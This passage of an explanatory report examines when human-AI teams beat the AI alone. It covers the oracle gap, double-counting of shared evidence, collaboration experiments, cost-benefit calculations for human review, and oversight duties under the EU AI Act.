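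These figures cover the extremes and do not show the average effect of using the AI, but they show that a gap measured from separate answers can largely disappear once people see the AI's advice. The researchers' later analyses suggest that nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. This did not seem to be because they made too little effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

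ChatBench workers more often made the opposite mistake of following the AI too rarely. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues built a statistical rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

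That is still below GPT-4o's own 88.4%, even though the rule used the model's accuracy on each question, which a real team would not know. Kong and colleagues measured this accuracy by having the model answer each question up to 50 times and marking the answers against the key. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. Telling people to trust the AI more would therefore have helped with GPT-4o but might have done harm with Llama.

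Kong and colleagues also estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a perfect reasoner would. This probably overstates their distrust, because the calculation assumes that each worker had the AI's accuracy over those repeated attempts as evidence, when each saw only one conversation. A worker who cannot tell whether the AI is right on all 50 attempts or only 30 has good reason to be more cautious.

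### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose accuracy through *correlation neglect*, which here means treating the AI's opinion as independent when it rests on evidence they already have. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and an AI that has seen the same shadow agrees. The AI may have added nothing, but the doctor could count its answer as a second piece of evidence and become too confident.

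*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how an AI's advice affects a person's accuracy. In the model, the effect is the gain from what the advice adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from combining the two badly. Advice makes a person less accurate when the loss is greater than the gain. The same six researchers later applied the model to ChatBench.

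In the model, the person and the AI each see some of a common pool of clues. Suppose that every clue is equally informative and that a person with 10 clues is right 80% of the time. The model's formulas then give these results:

| The AI's clues | AI alone | Team, if she counts shared clues twice | Team, if she counts every clue once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, none of which she has | 72% | 85% | 85% |
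| 5, all of which she has | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| 20, including all 10 of hers | 88% | 87% | 88% |

The first two AIs are equally accurate, but one raises her accuracy by 5 points and the other lowers it by 1. The third AI has all of her information and more, so she could match its accuracy by always following its advice. If she instead combines its evidence with her own as if the two were independent, she gives too much weight to the clues they share and does slightly worse than the AI alone.

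Distrust can limit the damage from a useless AI. If she gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of its proper weight, as Kong and colleagues estimate the ChatBench workers did, the second AI would barely affect her accuracy. But she would also gain less from the other two. The first team would score 83% instead of 85%, and the third 84% instead of 87%. Whether more trust would help therefore depends on how much information the AI provides that she lacks.

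The evidence that double-counting explains poor results in real teams is weaker than the theory. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances. They attribute this to radiologists imperfectly combining the AI's information with their own, which could involve double-counting or other mistakes.

On ChatBench, workers and AIs seemed to share little evidence. In Kong and colleagues' preferred estimate, workers already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Double-counting the shared evidence therefore could not have reduced team performance much.

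The data also leave it unclear how much workers allowed for the overlap. One method suggests they allowed for about a third of it, and another suggests all of it. The two methods also give different answers about which AI shared more evidence with the workers. Kong and colleagues can reject the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but they can rule out little else.

### Does a larger gap lead to a larger gain?

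Hemmer and colleagues' experiments give the most direct evidence because they deliberately varied the gap. In both experiments, the condition with the larger gap produced a larger gain and a higher capture, though people achieved only part of the improvement the gap allowed.

But neither experiment changed only the gap. The photographs gave people new evidence for judging the AI's price estimates, and the complementary AI's errors may have been unusually easy to spot. Either change could have raised the gain by making errors easier to recognise as well as by creating more recoverable cases. Each experiment also used only 15 cases, so neither shows how well the pattern holds across tasks.

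The ChatBench results suggest that the gap alone is a poor predictor, because a more accurate AI has more right answers that people can change to wrong ones. Suppose the gap is 5 points, and people correct 60% of recoverable cases but change 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. The team would score 0.5 points higher than an AI that is 50% accurate, but 1.5 points lower than one that is 90% accurate.

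Guo, Wu and Yiu's predictions (see the section on estimating the gap) do not answer the question either, because their theory does not cover people who change their minds after seeing the AI's advice. Such changes can increase or reduce the number of recoverable errors the team corrects.

None of these experiments directly tested whether the oracle gap predicts the gain from collaboration. A direct test would measure the gap for many human-AI pairs on several tasks, have the same pairs work together on new cases, and check whether the gap predicted the gain better than the separate accuracies of the person and the AI did. New cases matter because a small sample could happen to contain unusually many recoverable cases. If the same cases were used for both measurements, this would raise both the measured gap and the opportunity to gain, making the gap look like a better predictor than it is.

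## When collaboration produces answers that neither side had

A team can gain more than the oracle gap by averaging the existing answers, correcting one of them or working out a new one. Suppose the true value is 100, a person estimates 90 and an AI estimates 110. Both estimates are off by 10, so an oracle selector gains nothing by choosing between them and the oracle gap is zero, but their average is exactly right.

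When collaboration can produce answers that neither side had, only the reference's error limits how much the team can gain. In the running example, this raises the maximum gain from 10 points to 15.

### When averaging beats choosing

Averaging works in the example because the two estimates are on opposite sides of the truth. If the person had said 105, the average would be 107.5, which is worse than her own. Even with estimates on opposite sides, the average beats the better estimate only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller. With estimates of 90 and 140, the average is off by 15, while the person's estimate is off by only 10.

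A team can test averaging with the same answers it collected to measure the gap. It averages the person's and the AI's answers for each case and compares the error of the average with the reference's error. If the person and the AI tend to be too high on the same cases, averaging will remove little of the error. Byun and Wilder found that combining forecasts brought no gain on one of their two forecasting tasks. They suggest that developers may need to intervene during training to make a model's errors differ usefully from people's.

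### Complementarity across cases and within a case

Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, treat the joint decision as a weighted average and distinguish two ways of sharing the work. In *across-instance complementarity*, the human decides some cases and the model decides others. In *within-instance complementarity*, both contribute to the same case. If $w_i$ is the human's weight on case $i$ and $\bar{w}$ is the average weight, their two measures are

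$$c_{\text{across}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i-\bar{w})^2, \qquad c_{\text{within}} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (2w_i-1)^2.$$

Following the human on two cases out of four and the model on the other two gives an across-instance score of 0.25, the highest possible, and a within-instance score of 0. Giving the human a weight of 30% on every case gives an across-instance score of 0 and a within-instance score of 0.84. (The paper prints 0.84 for both, but its formula gives 0 for the across-instance score.) These scores describe how the two sides share the work, so a combination with a high score can still be inaccurate. An oracle selector gives each side a weight of either 0 or 1, so the oracle gap excludes any gain from blending the two answers to a case.

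In one simulation, the true value was the sum of ten features plus noise, and the simulated human and the model each saw only some of the features. The less their features overlapped, the more the best combination blended their predictions on each case instead of relying on one of them. A team whose people know things the AI doesn't should therefore consider combining answers as well as choosing between them.

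Even the best weighted average can miss the answer that the two sides could reach by sharing information. Suppose a typical house on a street sells for £200,000. A person knows that one house has a large garden, which adds £30,000, and the AI has information about its new roof, which adds £20,000. The person estimates £230,000 and the AI estimates £220,000, but the house is worth £250,000. Every weighted average of the two estimates falls between £220,000 and £230,000. The pair can reach the right figure only if one side shares its information about the garden or the roof with the other.

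Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, rule out such gains by assumption. They divide cases into types and assume that, within each type, the combined loss lies between the human's loss and the algorithm's. The combination can still beat both on average, as in one of their examples with two equally common types:

| | Human's loss | Algorithm's loss | Combined loss |
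|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combined loss is lower than both averages because the combination gives more weight to the better side on each type. Always following that side would reduce the loss to 0.275, the lowest their assumption allows.

They justify the assumption by saying that it describes someone who settles on a prediction between the human's and the algorithm's. But such a prediction can have a smaller loss than either. If the true value is 100, for example, the average of 90 and 110 is exactly right. They acknowledge that a real system could break the assumption, for example with a loss of 3% when the human's is 4% and the algorithm's is 6%. Their results on when complementarity is impossible therefore may not apply to a team that averages estimates or corrects drafts.

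### Questions with many options and open-ended work

When a question has more than two options, a pair may settle on an answer that neither first proposed. Suppose a doctor and an AI consider three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A doctor may answer A and an AI B, while their combined judgement favours C. If C is correct, this counts in the oracle gap as a case that both sides got wrong and no selector could fix. A team that records only first choices would not notice that both sides had nearly chosen C.

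In open-ended work such as writing code, correcting a draft is often more natural than choosing between two finished versions. Suppose a program needs three functions. The AI gets only the first two right, and a person working alone gets only the third right. Both programs fail, so the oracle gap on that task is zero. But the person could make the AI's program work by replacing its third function with their own.

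Some evidence suggests that people and AI do better together on this kind of work. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) summarises Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of more than 100 studies. On average, teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone at prediction tasks, but better at creation tasks, such as producing text or images. The freedom to revise may be one reason, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

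Revision also takes work, and Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* that much of it falls on the person. They interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built on language models. In what they call "weak collaboration", the person has to find the misunderstanding, supply the missing assumptions and steer the model back to the task. Teams tried to reduce this work by narrowing the task or asking the model to restate its assumptions. The study did not measure performance, so it doesn't show how well these remedies work.

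### Two experiments that allowed new answers

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. On the questions relevant here, the players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations, and could keep their own answer, adopt an AI's or give a new one.

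The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and at least one of the three answers was right 81.2% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more often than an oracle selector's would have been. This small difference is the net result of larger gains and losses. Players kept 98.0% of their right answers and adopted a right AI answer in 94.4% of the cases where only an AI had one. Those rates would give a final accuracy of about 78%, so the other 3.5 points or so must have come from right answers that were not among the original three.

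The size of this gain is uncertain. Gor and colleagues report that teams found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither side had it at first, but their other figures imply nearly a fifth. Software marked the AIs' answers, while human judges checked the marking of the teams' answers. If the software wrongly rejected an AI's answer and the team adopted it, the team would appear to have found an answer that neither side had. The question writers also designed the questions so that people and AIs would make up for each other's weaknesses, which probably made collaboration more successful than it would be on ordinary questions.

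In the second experiment of *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), 30 medical students each worked on four-option paediatric questions with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The student and the model answered separately, discussed the questions and answered again. On average, the accuracy of each pair's better member, usually the model, rose from 76.8% to 82.7%, and the other member's rose from 52.6% to 81.5%. The students chose which questions to discuss, about a third of the total, so the gains may not apply to the rest.

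This 5.9-point gain could have come entirely from choosing between the members' original answers. Sheffer and colleagues calculated that choosing by both members' confidence could have gained 10.7 points. An oracle selector would have gained at least as much, so the 5.9-point gain was well within the oracle gap.

In a related experiment, ten groups of three students discussed two-option questions. Their majority answers improved by 6.9 points, more than the 5.7 points they could have gained by choosing answers by confidence. The discussion therefore seems to have given them information beyond their stated confidence. But the result does not show that they found answers none of them had, because with only two options, at least one student already had the right answer whenever they disagreed.

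### When partners do worse together

Discussion can also make good partners worse. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on small mazes under three conditions:

1. One model saw the whole maze.
2. One model saw two partial maps that together showed the whole maze.
3. Two copies of the model each saw one of the partial maps and had to agree on every move.

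Almost all the models did worse in pairs than alone. Splitting the map did not by itself cause a clear drop for most of them, so the main difficulty was working together. In one conversation, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The agents did not immediately notice the mistake because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order.

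Davidson and colleagues reduced the problem by having a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over. Stronger models tended to begin by agreeing on how to describe the maze. All the participants were AI agents, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how people would do. But the drop does show that two partners' separate scores may be a poor guide to their joint performance.

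Sheffer and colleagues found a similar problem with three leading models of 2025. When two of them discussed medical questions, the better one's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.7%. The student-model pairs had improved, but they answered different questions under different rules, so we can't attribute the different outcome to including a person.

People can lose right answers or become more attached to wrong ones. One student in Sheffer and colleagues' experiment gave up a right answer after talking to a highly confident model that was wrong, and became more confident. In the trivia tournaments, when a player was wrong and one AI was right, the player usually adopted the AI's answer. But if the other AI agreed with the player's wrong answer, the player failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. The right answer was among the available answers in both cases, so the oracle gap does not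 reflect this difference.

Sheffer and colleagues also tested how well separate answers predict the gain from discussion. For 56 pairs and trios of people, models or both, they calculated the most each group could gain by choosing among its members' answers according to confidence. Predicting actual gains from this figure gave only 9% less squared error than predicting the average gain for every group. Even this reduction may be slightly overstated, because they calculated each group's potential and actual gains from the same initial answers. But the small number of questions per group made the actual gains noisy, so a larger study might find a stronger relationship.

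### Whether complementarity can be known in advance

Ferrario and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They call complementarity an "ex post construct", because nobody can tell whether a team beat both of its members until the right answers are known. A doctor who consults an AI about a patient doesn't yet know the right answer. Past success is also a poor guide to how long the advantage will last as the AI, the people or the cases change.

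They argue that a record of success is evidence that a particular way of working is reliable, which can justify accepting its results. The record belongs to the whole process, which includes the task, the AI and the rules for using it. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, though they do not conclude that it is useless. A person who always defers to a perfect AI is reliable but can't beat it, while two poor decision-makers can score higher together than either does alone and still be wrong most of the time.

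The objection applies equally to a model's accuracy, which also requires known answers. A test before deployment gets around this by using cases whose answers the team already knows. The team can then make two kinds of claim about similar future cases:

- If the final answer will always be one of the original answers, the gain is unlikely to exceed the measured oracle gap, allowing for the margin of error.
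- If people can write new answers, the team can expect roughly the gain that it measured in a pilot with the same way of working.

Supporting the first claim takes only separate answers from people and the AI, as long as people will still answer before they see the AI's answer. Supporting the second requires having people work with the AI. The doctor can't use either claim to decide whether to trust the AI about a particular patient.

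### A pilot that counts new answers

To extend the estimate to repair, a team can run a small pilot in which people answer alone, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer of any kind. It records all three answers alongside the answer key. Suppose the team in the running example does this for 200 cases:

| Before collaboration | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
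| AI right | 170 | 163 | 7 |
| Only the human right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Neither right | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The final answers are right in 178 cases, compared with 170 for the AI alone, a gain of 4 points. The team should also check where each changed answer came from. If people replaced 5 of the 7 lost answers with their own original answers and 2 with newly written ones, then choosing between the original answers gained 12 cases and lost 5, for a net gain of 7. New answers gained 3 and lost 2, for a net gain of 1, so most of the benefit would have come from choosing.

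The earlier formula for the gain now needs one more term:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{only human right})\times\text{quality} + P(\text{neither right})\times\text{repair} - P(\text{AI right})\times\text{harm}.$$

Here, *repair* is how often the collaboration reaches a right answer in cases that neither side got right. The other rates are also shares of all the cases in their groups. In the pilot, the terms are 10% × 60%, 5% × 30% and 85% × 4.1%, which again gives 4 points.

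The margin of error is about ±4.6 points, so a pilot of this size could not establish that the human-AI team beats the AI. The repair rate is even less certain, because 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. If the evaluators know from measuring the gap which cases the AI and people tend to get wrong, they can choose a better mixture of cases. With about 140 cases that the AI gets right, 40 that only people get right and 20 that neither gets right, the margin falls to about ±3.3 points once the evaluators weight each group by its share of the real work. They should use people who have not seen the cases before.

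Some people may improve just because they answer the questions a second time. In Sheffer and colleagues' experiment with groups of students, a control group answered again without any discussion, and its accuracy rose only from 76.6% to 77.3%. A team can include a similar control group that answers again without the AI, to see how much of the gain comes from the AI.

If people will see the AI's answer immediately in deployment, asking them to answer first could change the result. The team can instead randomly assign people to answer alone or to work with the AI as they would in deployment. Comparing the final answers with the AI's still gives the net gain. The team can no longer tell whether a particular person already had the right answer in mind, but it can count right answers that appear in neither the AI's output nor anything people wrote alone.

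For code or text, the team can have the AI's draft and the edited version marked by the same standard, without telling the markers which is which. It should count the errors people fixed and the errors they introduced, and record how long the editing took. For code, it can also run the same tests before and after the edits. The edited version may pass more tests overall but fail some that the draft passed, so the team should compare the results of each test as well as the totals.

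## Deciding whether to invest in collaboration

A pilot tells a team how many points of accuracy people add. Whether those points are worth buying depends on the cost of an error and the cost of the review. If reviewers check every case, the net value is

$$\text{net value} = N\,(g\,q\,B - a\,h\,C - k) - F.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $g$ is the oracle gap and $a$ is the share of cases the AI gets right. Quality, $q$, and harm, $h$, have the same meanings as before. $B$ is the value of correcting one of the AI's errors, $C$ is the cost of a new error, $k$ is the cost of reviewing one case, including any delay, and $F$ is the cost of training.

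In the running example, the gap is 10 points and the AI is right on 85% of the questions. Suppose a reviewer checks all 1,000 questions with a quality of 50%, so that she corrects 50 errors. Accuracy improves only if she spoils fewer than 50 of the 850 right answers:

$$h < \frac{g\,q}{a} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.5}{0.85} \approx 5.9\%.$$

At 3% harm, she spoils about 25 right answers, and the gain is 2.45 points.

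Suppose the team handles 20,000 such cases a year and every error, old or new, costs it $100. Review takes four minutes at $30 an hour, or $2 a case. The delay costs another 10 cents a case, and training costs $4,000 a year. Review removes 490 errors a year, which saves $49,000. It costs $46,000, so the team gains $3,000 a year.

The total cost is $2.30 a case, so if an error costs $100, the gain must exceed 2.3 percentage points. The harm rate the team can tolerate falls from 5.9% to about 3.2%. If the team is unsure what an error costs, it can calculate the break-even value instead. With a gain of 2.45 points, review pays if an error costs more than about $94.

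*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends reporting a figure like this, which it calls the break-even defect cost and measures in minutes, because readers can compare it with their own stakes. Ignoring delay and training, the four minutes of review in the example save time overall if an error takes more than about 163 minutes to deal with later.

The table shows the team's yearly profit or loss at other levels of quality and harm.

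| Quality | 1% harm | 3% harm | 5% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$3,000 | −$37,000 | −$71,000 |
| 50% | +$37,000 | +$3,000 | −$31,000 |
| 70% | +$77,000 | +$43,000 | +$9,000 |

Each percentage point of harm cancels the gain from 8.5 percentage points of quality, because the AI has 850 right answers that could be spoiled and only 100 recoverable errors. Eliminating the 3% harm would therefore help as much as raising quality from 50% to 75.5%.

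Quality also depends on how long reviewers spend on each case. Lijo uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly and then levels off. If reviewers can correct half of the recoverable errors in four minutes, the formula predicts they will correct 75% in eight minutes and 87.5% in twelve. In the example, each extra four minutes would cost $2 a case, but the second four would bring in $2.50 and the third only $1.25. This assumes that harm stays the same, but a reviewer who looks for longer may find more reasons to overturn a right answer.

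The value of a correction may change suddenly at a threshold. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US law that will require states to pay at least 5% of their food benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. A state that reduced its error rate from 6.2% to 5.9% would avoid this charge, but a further reduction to 5.6% would save it nothing more in penalties.

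### Why a small gap is more conclusive than a large one

At the example's prices, reviewing every case cannot pay for itself if the gap is below 2.3 points, even with perfect quality and no harm. If 2 of 400 test cases are recoverable, the 95% upper limit on the gap is about 1.8 points, so the team can drop the plan without measuring quality or harm.

If 8 of the 400 cases are recoverable, the estimated gap is 2 points but the upper limit is 3.9, so the team can't yet rule the plan out. It could test more cases or use what it knows about its reviewers. If they are unlikely to correct more than half of the recoverable cases, the gap would have to be at least 4.6 points, which is above the upper limit, so the team can stop.

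A small gap is a reason not to pay people to choose between existing answers in every case. People who write new answers could still improve results by more than the gap, and reviewing a small group of cases where the AI makes most of its recoverable errors may be worthwhile.

A large gap is much less conclusive. In the running example, a reviewer with 50% quality and 7% harm would lower accuracy by about a point, even though the gap is 10 points. A large gap only justifies paying for a pilot to measure how many errors people correct and how many they introduce.

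A small gap leaves little room for mistakes. In Hu's results for graduate-level science questions, there were 18 recoverable cases and 283 right first answers, so even a selector that corrected all 18 would need a harm rate below 18/283, or about 6.4%, to improve accuracy. One of Hu's two model-based selectors exceeded that limit, so it would have lowered accuracy even if it had corrected all 18. The other made 15 right answers wrong, so it would have had to correct at least 16 of the 18 to improve accuracy. On the programming problems, the limit was about 16%. These selectors were all software, but the same calculation would apply to people.

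### Other ways to spend the money

Before paying for review, the team should find out what else the $46,000 could buy. A stronger model is the easiest alternative to test, because the team already has cases with an answer key. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives prices per million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) for two models OpenAI released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10.

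If each case takes 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, Astra costs 12 cents a case and Sol costs 3 cents. Switching all 20,000 cases from Sol to Astra would add $1,800 a year. Review costs about $94 for each error it removes, so the switch would be better value if it removed at least 20 errors a year, or 0.1% of cases.

Models are not always so cheap to run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page puts the model's average cost at its highest effort setting at $6.24 per task on the company's own set of tests, which would pay for more than 12 minutes of the reviewer's time. The highest setting was also poor value compared with the "high" setting, because it used more than twice as many output tokens but raised the score only from 55 to 57.

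Drawing more answers from the same model can help if the answers vary. On Hu's mathematics problems, choosing the most common of five answers, after software had grouped equal ones, scored 6 points higher than a single answer. On the science questions, a majority vote of five scored 1.7 points below the first answer. Hu advises comparing any checking system with drawing more answers, and including the cost of running automatic tests.

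Automatic checks are hard to beat when they are as reliable as Hu's public tests, which did no harm. In other kinds of work, software may be more useful for showing reviewers where to look. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of checking US food-benefit cases before payment. In one, reviewers searched the cases that a statistical model ranked as riskiest. In the other, an AI flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that did not match the payslip. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

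This advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but the AI's performance was also assumed. In the main simulation, the AI flagged 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags were correct. Reviewers needed five minutes per flag and ten minutes to search one part of a case without a flag. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that AI's ability to find these errors is largely unproven. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors. In the running example, new errors cancel half of the corrections, so a real system could save much less.

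### Finding the cases worth reviewing

A team may gain more by sending only some cases to people. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example fall into three types that the team can recognise in advance. The table assumes 50% quality and 3% harm for each type, and its last column leaves out training.

| Type | Questions | AI right | Recoverable | Net errors removed | Value minus review and delay |
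|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 570 | 15 | −9.6 | −$2,220 |
| Mixed | 250 | 200 | 30 | 9.0 | +$375 |
| Unusual | 150 | 80 | 55 | 25.1 | +$2,195 |

Reviewing the routine questions adds more errors than it removes. If the team reviews only the other two types, the gain rises from 2.45 to 3.4 points, yearly profit rises from $3,000 to $47,400, and the cost of removing an error falls from $94 to about $30.

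The team can look for such groups in three steps:

1. List what it knows about a case before anyone reviews it, such as the type of question, the AI's confidence, whether repeated runs agree and how much money is at stake.
2. Use half of the marked cases to calculate the net value of review for each group, as in the table.
3. Select the groups with a positive value and check them on the other half, since some will have looked good by luck.

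It is better to look for recoverable cases than for cases the AI is likely to get wrong, because people may be no better at the hardest ones. Chohlas-Wood's risk model, for example, predicts payment errors but not whether a reviewer could correct them. It is still a good example of testing on later cases, since the model was trained on cases from 2022 and 2023 and the simulation used cases from 2024. A team that tests its groups this way can see whether the pattern lasts.

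Marking enough cases in every group can be expensive. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) presents a method that learns, as labels come in, which tasks most need human labels. It matched the precision of dividing labels evenly among tasks with up to 22.7% fewer labels. The method was designed to estimate quantities accurately rather than to correct individual answers, so it may suit measuring gaps better than the review itself.

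The AI's own confidence can also determine which cases go to people. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. For each system, it looked for the rule that sent the fewest cases to people while bringing the combined accuracy of the AI and its human reviewers up to a target, then tested that rule on new cases. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's.

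A team that chose between these systems by accuracy would pick the one that needed more review. But both review rates are high for a gain of 3 or 4 points. A perfect reviewer who checked a random 39.2% of the first system's cases would add more than 10 points, which suggests that the researchers assumed fallible reviewers or required a wide safety margin. Most of them work for Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services, and the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

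### When to measure again

The oracle gap over a model cannot exceed the model's error rate, so an old estimate can become useless as the model improves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond, the science questions Hu used. No selector, human or software, could add more than 4 points to that score. Even a selector that corrected every error would need a harm rate below about 4.2% to improve the score.

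The gap in Hu's experiment was small for a different reason. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, and a human partner might have corrected many more of its errors. With Astra, a human partner has few errors to correct on that test, but other tests may leave more room. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, which leaves up to 40.7 points for a partner to add.

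A better model can make review cost more than it saves. In the running example, suppose a new model is right on 90% of the questions and the gap falls to 6 points. With the same 50% quality and 3% harm, the gain falls from 2.45 points to 0.3. Review would then save $6,000 a year but still cost $46,000.

A team that takes six months to build a review system should plan to measure the oracle gap again before launch, because a better model may have replaced the one it tested. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. According to company figures reported by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

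The team should measure the oracle gap again when it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, and when its staff or cases change substantially. Changing a model's settings can matter as much as switching to a new model. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. Even if nothing obvious has changed, the team should mark a random sample of new cases every few months.

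Most of this work takes little effort if the team has kept its test cases and people's unaided answers. If the recalculated gap is still large enough, the team can put the old quality and harm rates into the formula for a rough answer. It needs a new pilot only if that answer is favourable or close to break-even.

At some point the model may be accurate enough to use without review. In the example, this happens when its error rate falls below 2.3%, because review would then not be worthwhile even if it corrected every error. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need about 130 marked cases with no errors. Lijo gives a higher-stakes case in which finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 0.85%, which would take 352 error-free cases to establish. Lijo's model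 leaves out the harm that reviewers do, so the true threshold is probably somewhat higher.

Reviewers also need to know the AI's current error rate. Lijo had an AI model check drafts written by another AI against company filings. When he gave the reviewing model an error rate one-tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used a single AI reviewer, so people may react less strongly. But a team that moves an AI to harder cases should warn its reviewers that the old error rate no longer applies.

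### Reasons for human involvement that the gap does not measure

The law may require people to oversee an AI even if they would not make it more accurate. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

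The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Where the rule applies, the organisation must have both checks done even if the oracle gap is zero.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products.

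Outside the biometric rule, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk but does not specify how many cases people must check. The measurements in this section can still help a team with a legal duty to find the cheapest arrangement that satisfies it, but they cannot justify removing people altogether.

An organisation may also want a person to be accountable for each decision, for example so that customers can challenge it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh warn that this can give a person the blame without the power to prevent mistakes. They studied how scientists in a biology laboratory supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and be able to control it and step in before a mistake causes damage. This takes time, training and authority,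 so a reviewer with four minutes a case and no power to stop the system adds little accountability by approving its decisions.

Rare but expensive errors, like the missed frauds in an earlier example, can also justify review. Suppose that one case in 10,000 would lead to a loss of $1 million, and that reviewers would prevent half of these losses. Review would be worth an extra $50 a case, far more than its cost of $2.30. But it would raise accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 cases would probably include none of these errors.

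Chatrath and colleagues' method allows for this with a separate limit on severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. But the benefit depends on whether reviewers would catch half of the disasters. Passi and Singh point out that a very reliable system can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. The team can measure how many serious errors its reviewers catch by planting some among ordinary cases.
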